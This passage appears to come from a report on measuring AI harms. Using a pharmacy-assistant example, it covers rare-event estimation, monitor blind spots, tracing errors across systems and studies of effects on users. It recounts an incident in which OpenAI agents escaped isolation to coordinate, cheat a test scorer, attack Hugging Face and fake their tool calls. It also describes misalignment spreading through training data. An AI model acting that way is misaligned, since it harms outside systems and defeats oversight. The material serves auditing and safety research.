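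Suppose the 30,000 answers came from 1,000 customers with 30 answers each. Statisticians adjust for this grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per customer and ρ measures how similar the verdicts on one customer's answers are. ρ is 0 if those verdicts are no more alike than verdicts on different customers' answers, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 30,000 answers provide about as much information as 4,400 independent ones. The upper bound is then nearly 7 in 10,000, which no longer supports the pharmacy's claim.

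The pharmacy could avoid much of this problem by choosing 30,000 customers at random and checking one answer from each. This would estimate the average risk per customer. To estimate the rate across all answers, the pharmacy would need to give more weight to customers who received many. If it already has a clustered sample in which some answers were unsafe, it can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole customers instead of single answers. Unsafe answers to different customers can also share a cause, such as a misprinted leaflet that affects everyone who takes the same tablets.

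Monitors can also miss the same cases. Two monitors with 90% recall would together miss 1% of unsafe cases if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed exactly the same ones. Independence also matters for a popular method of estimating missed cases, which ecologists call capture–recapture. If monitor A finds 80 unsafe conversations, monitor B finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, then A found 80% of B's cases. If their errors are independent, we can assume A also found 80% of all cases, which gives an estimated total of 100.

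But suppose there were really 200 unsafe conversations, half of them in Polish, and neither monitor can detect unsafe content in Polish. The two lists would be the same as in the first example, and the estimate would still be 100. When both monitors miss the same kinds of conversations, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the method underestimates the total.

An audit can reduce this risk by using tools with different weaknesses. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, for instance, never uses the labeller under audit as one of the extra classifiers that help choose the sample. If all the monitors share a blind spot, only a reviewer who can recognise the missed cases will reveal it.

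### Comparing months, messages and users

Updating a monitor can make the number of flags fall even as unsafe conversations become more common. Suppose 0.1% of the chain's conversations are unsafe and its monitor has 90% recall and 99% specificity, which produces about 10,900 flags per million conversations. The chain then installs a version with 99.5% specificity and the same recall, and in the same month the share of unsafe conversations doubles to 0.2%. Flags fall to about 6,800 per million, and a manager who sees only the flag count might conclude that safety has improved.

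To compare the two months fairly, the chain should run both versions on the same conversations for a while. Better still, it can run the new version on a stored random sample from the earlier month and have pharmacists review samples from both months under one rubric. If it no longer has the earlier conversations, it should leave a marked break between the two months in the chart's line.

The rate per user can also be much higher than the rate per message. If each message has a probability p of getting a dangerous answer, a user who sends k messages has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of getting at least one. If p is 1 in 10,000 and each user sends 60 messages a year, about 0.6% of users, or 1 in 167, would get a dangerous answer each year.

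This formula also assumes that dangerous answers occur independently of one another. If the pharmacy's 10,000 customers each send 60 messages a year, the assistant gives about 60 dangerous answers. They might go to 60 different people or all to ten people whose files contain errors. The rate per message is the same either way, but in the second case the pharmacy could fix the problem by correcting ten files. The pharmacy should count affected customers directly where it can and publish that number beside the rate per message.

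### Failures too rare for ordinary samples

Some failures matter even when they are too rare for a random sample to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its replays of past conversations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day could produce nearly 5,000 such failures in that time. At a rate of one in ten million, a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one case.

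The forecasts are approximate even above that limit. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. Most of these came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts from public data. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real usage across 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For 95% of the forecasts, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check a claim such as the pharmacy's. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents than for the others,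 so the method would be a poor guide to wrong refill requests. A model judge graded the replayed answers. If it also graded the real ones, its false alarms could have made the forecast and real rates of the rarest behaviours look closer than they were.

Developers can study rarer failures by changing how they generate answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed input. Researchers first create a less safe version of the model, called the proposal model, which produces the harmful response more often. They then weight each of its responses by how likely the original model was to write it:

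weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the proposal model

Suppose the original model recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 responses and the proposal model does so once in five. In 1,000 responses, the proposal model gives about 200 dangerous doses with an average weight of 0.00005. Their combined weight is 0.01, and dividing that by the 1,000 responses gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 responses to find one case.

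The method can fail if the proposal model makes different mistakes from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. For example, half of the original model's dangerous answers might recommend taking a weekly drug daily, an error that the proposal model makes only once in a million responses. A run of 1,000 responses from the proposal model would almost certainly miss this error, so the estimate would be about half the true rate. If one such answer did appear, its weight would be 5, and the estimate would jump to about 500 times the true rate.

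False alarms cause similar trouble. Safe responses have an average weight of about 1.25 in this example, because the proposal model writes them slightly less often than the original does. If the judge wrongly marks one of the 1,000 responses as harmful, the estimate rises to more than 100 times the true rate. People should therefore check every response with a large weight that the judge marks as harmful.

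*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does not need a second model. It samples from the original model but devotes more of the computation to partly written responses that seem informative about the rare event. Weighted-ensemble methods usually do this by copying a promising partial response and dividing its weight among the copies, so the copying doesn't bias the estimate. However, promising responses can be hard to recognise early. If a dangerous answer looks ordinary until its last few words, copying it earlier helps little.

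Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller test. In 2025, Anthropic fitted a trend to the results of a small set of queries and used it to forecast the risk across a much larger set, for example from 900 queries to 90,000. For dangerous information, such as instructions for making harmful chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough to decide where to test further.

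Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, can find failures that all of these methods miss. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is. A tester who gets the model to give a dangerous dose on the thousandth attempt has not measured a rate of 1 in 1,000, because she chose each attempt to make the failure more likely.

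The pharmacy also has to multiply the rate for a fixed input by how often customers send that input. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one particular question 1% of the time, and that question makes up 1 in 50,000 messages, the question leads to one dangerous answer in 5 million messages. To estimate the overall rate, the pharmacy would have to add up these figures for every kind of question its customers ask, including ones nobody has thought to test.

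Models may also behave differently in tests and in use, and the direction of the difference is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests would have overstated how often these models ignored warnings in real use. The tests were still useful for ranking models, because models that scored better on them tended to do better in production.

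## Tracing effects on other AI systems and software

A monthly error rate counts each wrong refill request from a pharmacy's AI assistant once, regardless of its effects on other systems. One wrong request might go no further than the ordering agent, while another might change the medication list at the customer's hospital. To tell these cases apart, the pharmacy has to trace each error from its assistant into systems that other companies run.

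### Five routes of propagation

An AI system can affect other systems by acting on their software, sending messages to their agents or leaving text that those systems later retrieve. Developers can also train new models on its outputs or, if its weights are open, modify a copy of the model.

| Route | Example | Record that would reveal it | Where the trail usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on other software | The assistant orders 20 mg, and the pharmacy's software copies the strength into the customer's file | The tool call and the file's change history | An overnight job that merges many changes without recording the request behind each one |
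| Messages to other agents | The assistant tells the wholesaler's agent that the customer "now takes 20 mg" | Both agents' traces, with an identifier for the message | The edge of the wholesaler's system, or a channel that nobody logs |
| Stored text | The assistant saves a note, and another agent retrieves it months later | A log of who wrote the note and who retrieved it | A copy of the note that has lost its provenance label |
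| Outputs reused as training data | A developer trains a new model on the assistant's answers | A list of the sources in the training set and of the models trained on it | The point where the developer mixes the answers into a larger collection |
| Modified copies of an open-weight model | The pharmacy publishes its customised model, and a clinic adapts it | A record of the model that each copy came from | The download |

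Actions are usually the easiest to trace because most databases can keep a history of changes. But if the assistant and the pharmacy's staff share a login, the history can't show which of them changed the strength.

Messages are harder to trace because the receiving agent may reword them. It might turn "now takes 20 mg" into "dose doubled", and a search for the original wording would find nothing.

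Stored text adds a delay between an error and its effects. In the earlier example, the assistant saved a mistaken note in March and used it in September. If the pharmacy deletes conversations after 90 days, an investigator in September can find the note but not the conversation that produced it.

The last two routes are even harder to trace. A finished model is a large collection of numbers and doesn't include a list of the documents it was trained on. If the pharmacy publishes a model and later finds a fault, it can remove the file from its website, but it can't count or recall copies already downloaded. A hash of the file would identify exact copies, but any further training changes the hash.

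Two systems may make the same mistake because both read the same misprinted leaflet, so a shared mistake doesn't prove that one passed it to the other. The pharmacy has to show that the second system received something from the first before the second system made the mistake. It can then rerun the second system with and without that input, as it did with the leaflet.

### What the tracing tools prove

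*Trace identifiers* can link records across companies as well as within one. The pharmacy's software sends the identifier with the refill request, usually in a standard header. The wholesaler's software stores it with its own spans and passes it on to the warehouse. If a customer complains, each company can search its logs for the identifier, 7f3a.

A matching identifier is good evidence that the records belong to the same request, but it doesn't show that either record is accurate. It also doesn't prove who sent the request, because anyone who sees an identifier can copy it. The method works only if every company passes on the identifier and keeps its logs. If one service starts a new trace, the pharmacy can match the records by order number 5530 instead, which the companies probably keep for billing.

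*Agent identifiers* name the agent that sent a message and the company that runs it. Another agent could use the same name, so a digital signature is stronger evidence. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used. To learn which company the key belongs to, the wholesaler needs a trusted register that links public keys to companies. The pharmacy must also give each agent its own key, or the signature will identify only the pharmacy.

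*Signed content records* apply the same method to documents and images. The supplier of a leaflet could attach a signed record of the leaflet's hash, author and edits. C2PA, an industry standard for content provenance, works this way. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the signed content since the key holder signed it, but the content may already have contained a misprint. The method only works if other companies preserve the record when they pass the leaflet on and readers check it. A missing record proves nothing, because software can accidentally remove it when converting the file to another format.

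*Watermarks* are statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's outputs. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, anew at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Someone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, and the count would rarely exceed 115 by chance. A count of 140 would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

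Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is the same, but ordinary text would produce a count at least that high about 6% of the time. A refill request is even less suitable because the model can't choose between "10 mg" and "20 mg". Heavy rewording can remove a watermark. The method works only if the developer adds the pattern and shares either the key or a detector, and people who run an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off. A positive result suggests which model wrote the text, but it doesn't identify the request or the customer.

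*Dataset lineage* is a record of where training data came from, how the developer filtered it and which models trained on it. It can prove that the assistant's answers were in a new model's training set, but not that they changed the model's behaviour. To test that, the developer would have to train another copy without those answers and compare the two. Lineage also depends on every supplier labelling its data, since one unlabelled collection can obscure the origin of everything in it.

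### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from good records, even without most of these tools. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face together in July 2026.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other while they worked on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. One agent found that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages and that other agents could read the folders' names. On 8 July it used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and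 about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents' main shared aim was to find a way to cheat the test's scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face's data would show how the scorer worked. One agent gave its notes to another with a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. On 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

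METR reconstructed these events from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and each transcript contained one agent's actions and chain of thought. Transcripts included both the messages an agent posted and the ones it read, so investigators could link one agent to another by matching a message that appeared in both of their transcripts. They could also follow longer sequences of these links. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received assignments that originated with the main coordinator, in some cases through other agents.

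#### Checking whether the records were complete

To find out how many transcripts were missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, often because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not attribute the last message to anyone.

METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly optimistic, because one of the 100 sampled messages was unattributed and the true unattributed share could plausibly be as high as about 5%. The sample also came from the main board, so it did not cover messages sent elsewhere. METR found that agents had used other channels, but believes those channels carried only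 a small minority of the relevant messages.

This check also showed that the first transcripts METR received contained only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any transcript that mentioned the board's location produced 1,196. METR did not learn that agents had successfully faked some of their tool calls until it received the larger set. An investigator who accepts a company's selection of suspicious transcripts may therefore underestimate the size of an incident and miss some of its most important features.

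#### Establishing who influenced whom

The order of events matters because an agent can't copy a message it has not yet read. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a command that displayed it, and estimated the times in between. When METR hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The method is therefore much better at ordering events an hour apart than a minute apart, though errors could reach hours where there were few known times.

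Even when the order of events is correct, it does not prove that one agent copied another. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. A second agent did the same about five hours later, but METR believes it had the idea independently, because it described a mailbox as a new convention in its chain of thought. A third agent inspected an existing mailbox, wrote that it would use the convention and created its own. From the folders alone, one idea would have appeared to spread through all three agents, but the transcripts supported only one clear case of copying.

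There is also no good estimate of how much the board increased the number of attackers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's analysis included only those that had used the board. Comparing them with similar agents that never found the board would give a better estimate, although those agents might have had easier tasks and so less reason to look for help.

Investigators could also test this by replaying several agents together, but that is much harder than rerunning one customer's request. As with a customer's conversation, the recorded messages are reliable only up to the first change, so investigators would have to rerun all the agents many times, with the same shared software and similar timing. METR could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI's replay, described earlier, fed recorded activity to a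 monitor and did not rerun the agents.

If the model were available, investigators could run a smaller, more practical experiment by rerunning one agent with and without a particular message. This would estimate the message's direct effect on that agent, but not its effect on everyone the agent later contacted.

#### Testing whether the records were genuine

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. The agents had found a way to make the transcript record one command while the system ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts contained the steps that agents took to set up the deception, so investigators could still detect that something was wrong, but they could not rely on the recorded command as proof of what had run.

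The agents had a similar problem identifying one another, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July some of them began to sign messages. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proved that a message came from whoever had published the key, but no register connected the key to a particular agent. At least one agent also seemed to trust a signed message without checking the signature.

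METR instead identified authors by matching the messages to the transcripts. This took an unusual amount of access and computing, including roughly $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. AI agents did most of the analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The broad account is well supported because investigators could compare two sources, but individual anecdotes deserve more caution, especially where only an AI agent had read the surrounding transcript.

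### Traits that pass through training data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that training on another model's outputs may be unsafe even after a developer filters out everything that looks dangerous. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

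1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, which means training an existing model further. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

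A student model sometimes acquires its teacher model's preference. In one test, students named owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or simple mathematical steps.

In a more worrying experiment, the researchers used a teacher they had made misaligned. Its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026). The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. The article also reports that the mechanism was unclear and that most of the traits were simple, so it's uncertain how well the result applies to more complex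 behaviour.

Later experiments found the effect in more settings but also showed that it can be fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, two open-weight models, but not in Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A setting called rank controls the addition's size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained the whole model.

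How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the instructions it received. Before training, the student, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% at the best rank, when it had the same standard instructions in training and testing. In another run, the researchers trained the student with instructions that introduced it as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with those instructions, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's standard ones.

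The title claims that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but these experiments can't establish that for all models. The original study reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. The replication gives good reason to doubt that the effect is universal, but a developer can't assume that a particular training run is safe.

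Propagation is hard to trace in practice because the numbers look harmless. Reading the data or searching it for the word "wolf" wouldn't reveal the link. A lineage record with the teacher's name and version would at least help investigators identify which model to examine. They should then test the student with both the instructions it had in training and those it has in use, because a test with only one set could miss the trait.

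### Auditing cascades instead of single models

Most of the links described so far cross a boundary between components or companies, so an audit of a single model would not cover them. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors should examine the cascade, meaning how components affect one another as data passes between them.

In one example, an employee tells his company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. Another model then writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report, so a passing remark becomes a workplace case. Testing the whole chatbot from the outside would reveal the bad result, but not which component caused it or who should fix it.

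Neumann and Singh distinguish two approaches. An auditor can trace the components to learn how their effects combine, or trace the companies and people who control those components to learn who could have prevented the result. The second is often harder because usually no one can observe all the components. Publishing a model's weights lets auditors examine the model, but the database, filters and instructions around it may remain private.

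Aviation offers a precedent. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe aircraft audits that use independent auditors, follow a traceable process and test for faults at the level where they occur. Testing for a fault in how two parts interact therefore requires testing them together. By contrast, they report that only 3% of the measures in Rismani and colleagues' review assessed a full AI system.

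Cascade audits could require too many tests. A system with five components, each with three possible versions, has 243 combinations. Agents add to the problem because they can choose new tools while they work, so nobody can list every combination in advance. Auditors could instead trace a random sample of real requests from start to finish and add tests for the combinations that could cause the most damage. Model tests would still be useful for finding faults that appear in every system that uses the model, and Neumann and Singh want cascade audits to complement them.

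There is still little evidence that such audits work. Neumann and Singh offer an argument and an example, but do not measure how the two approaches compare. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examined how systems fit together. Of these, 65.5% proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. They searched the database in November 2024, so their review misses most work on recent agents.

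### Estimating the size of a cascade

A simple model shows how much an incomplete trail can matter. Let R be the average number of other systems that each affected system directly affects. If the first system affects R others, they affect R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first system, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

The formula works only if R is below 1. At R = 0.8, one faulty system leads to an expected total of five affected systems, and at R = 0.96, to 25. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit in theory. In practice, the spread would end when it ran out of systems to affect or someone stopped it.

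Now suppose the logs contain a random half of the links. An investigator who starts with the first system will see only half of its direct effects, and will also miss everything that followed from the missing ones. The measured value of R is then half the true value:

| True R | True expected total | Measured R | Total visible in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
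| 0.96 | 25 | 0.48 | 1.9 |

The first and last cases differ by a factor of more than 12 but look much the same in the logs. Doubling the visible total doesn't correct the error, since at R = 0.8 it would give about 3.3 instead of 5.

The investigator should correct R for links missing from the logs before calculating the total. If the logs contain half the links and measured R is 0.4, true R is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. To estimate the share of links in the logs, the investigator can take a random sample of known effects from the receiving systems and try to trace each one back, much as METR did with messages. The estimate has to be precise. If the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 60%, the low end gives an R of 0.95 and an expected total of about 21, while the high end gives an R of 0.67 and an expected total of about 3.

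The number of systems a fault reaches also varies widely around the average. If the number of systems that each affected system passes the fault to follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 0.8, about 45% of faults never spread beyond the first system. The average is still five systems because a few faults spread widely. A pharmacy that traces three faults and finds no spread therefore has little reason to conclude that R is close to zero, because it would get the same result about 9% of the time even at R = 0.8.

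In the model, R is constant and effects are independent, but neither was true of the Hugging Face incident. One message on the board could reach hundreds of agents at once, and most agents on the board had already joined by the height of the attack. Many agents then stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't determine. A single value of R would describe that sequence badly, though it might be reasonable for a wrong strength that passes from one customer record to another.

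The model also shows why the pharmacy should check its logs before concluding that a safeguard has worked. If the ordering agent begins to block half of the mistakes that would otherwise spread, R falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the expected total from 5 to 1.7. If a software update instead stops the logs from recording half of the links, the figures calculated from the logs fall by the same amount. The pharmacy can tell which happened by comparing its records with the wholesaler's.

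## Tracing effects on users and testing for harm

When a wrong refill request gets past the ordering agent and the warehouse, it affects a customer, but the pharmacy's logs stop at delivery. The pharmacy has to make four separate findings before it can say that its assistant hurt her. The customer who asked about ibuprofen is a good example, because taking it for weeks alongside some blood-pressure tablets can damage the kidneys.

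| Finding | At the pharmacy | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A risky conversation occurred | The assistant said daily ibuprofen was fine | The trace, graded by a pharmacist |
| The user acted on it | She took ibuprofen every day for six weeks | Her own account, or a record of what she bought |
| Damage followed | Her kidney function dropped | A blood test, and an earlier one to compare it with |
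| The damage would not otherwise have happened | With correct advice, her kidneys would have been fine | A comparison with similar people who got correct advice |

The last row contains two causal questions: whether ibuprofen damaged the customer's kidneys, and whether she took it because of the assistant's advice. A doctor can often answer the first by ruling out other illnesses and checking whether her kidneys recover when she stops taking it. But she might have taken ibuprofen whatever the assistant told her. Suppose 30% of customers who get the bad advice then take ibuprofen daily, compared with 10% of those who get good advice. By the same reasoning as with the misprinted leaflet, about two in three of the daily users in the first group take it because of the bad advice.

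### Studies that read conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

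For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people.

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. It accepted some false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and false alarms can distort the estimates considerably when the signs are this rare. The three groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if they are the same users every week, to about 8%, if they are different users each week.

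Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental-health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This doesn't show whether clinicians would agree on which users were in crisis. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. That is evidence of a smaller hazard, but OpenAI did not measure what happened to the users.

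### Why prevalence among users is not an effect

Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's users would have been planning suicide this week even if ChatGPT didn't exist, and all of them mention it in a conversation. The measured share is then 0.15%, although the system has had no effect. The measured share would also be 0.15% if the rate without ChatGPT were 0.10% and the conversations had caused the rest, or if that rate were 0.20% and the conversations had helped a quarter of those people.

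Researchers can't tell these cases apart from chat logs alone, because they need to know how comparable people fare without the system. Comparing users with the general population would not solve this, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot that is available at 3 a.m. The share can also rise because users have come to trust the system and reveal more.

### Looking for signs that users acted

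In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to link risky conversations to users' actions. They used Clio and classifiers to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied disempowerment, which they define as a person having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not truly their own, or acting against their own values.

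The main measure is disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. The most common severe form was reality distortion, in which the model might confirm a user's delusion or invent information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% on software development.

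The researchers then searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money.

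Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since a user who regrets an action may never go back and tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the rates. The 0.018% amounts to about 270 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 false cases. When the severity ratings were validated, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale. A moderate case rated "severe" would pass that test, so the result is weak evidence of how many of the 270 were genuine.

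Even a genuine case does not show that Claude caused the damage. Someone who left a partner after Claude called him toxic might have left anyway, and might be better off. The researchers make no causal claim. They are equally cautious about their finding that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent feedback on. Changes in who sends feedback could explain the rise.

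### Measuring people: the OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, one observational and one experimental. Because the studies examined similar questions, comparing them shows what each design can and can't establish.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the observational part. The researchers used classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

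Some users' conversations became more emotional over time. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model caused this or whether something in the users' lives did, such as a bereavement. The survey was also voluntary, so the people who answered may differ from those who did not.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. This gave nine groups, which should have differed only by chance at the start.

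The differences between the groups were all very small. After an adjustment for time spent chatting, participants with the neutral voice scored 0.04 lower on loneliness than those with text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and those with the engaging voice scored 0.03 lower. The two voice groups also scored lower on emotional dependence, by 0.07 and 0.11 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 but lowered dependence by 0.06.

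Adjusting for time is a weakness because the assigned version affected how long people chatted, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who chatted for equally long can therefore undo some of the balance that randomisation created. Someone who chats with a text chatbot for ten minutes a day may be a different sort of person from someone who chats with the engaging voice for that long.

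The result most relevant to harm was observational. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may have made them lonelier, or feeling lonely during the month may have led them to use it more.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused this. The trial can therefore show how versions of ChatGPT compare, but not whether using any of them is better or worse than using none.

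Dropout is another problem, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task for three days in a row or did not keep to the assigned mode. If people who felt worse with text were more likely to quit than people who felt worse with voice, the remaining text users would look healthier than the original group, and the trial would understate the difference between text and voice.

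### What the 2026 trials add

Of the 2026 trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing whether people would be better off without AI. The trial recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group (306 people) and for one day in the other (319 people). The one-day block gave the comparison group a similar experience of the study without changing their habits much.

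Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a shift that would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The p-value was 0.028, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. This group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. There was no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being.

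The participants' comments suggest a mechanism in which AI replaces some contact with other people. In 7.7% of the replies about their social lives, people in the 14-day group said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A pharmacy assistant could similarly replace chats that customers used to enjoy at the counter, even if it made no mistakes.

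Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 people answered that survey, 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the comparison group. If the least lonely people in the comparison group were the most likely to skip it, this difference would overstate the effect.

The trial has other limitations. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most. They also knew how long their own block lasted, so anyone who expected a break from AI to be good for them might have let that expectation influence their answers. The trial measured the effect of taking AI away from regular users, which may differ from the effect of giving it to new ones.

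Zhao and colleagues found that people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break, but that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not. This fits poorly with the simple theory that each extra minute adds to loneliness, and is another reason not to treat the link between time and loneliness in the 2025 trial as causal.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that isolated one behaviour of the model, sycophancy. The trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference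 of 0.20 standard deviations. The time they spent with others did not detectably change.

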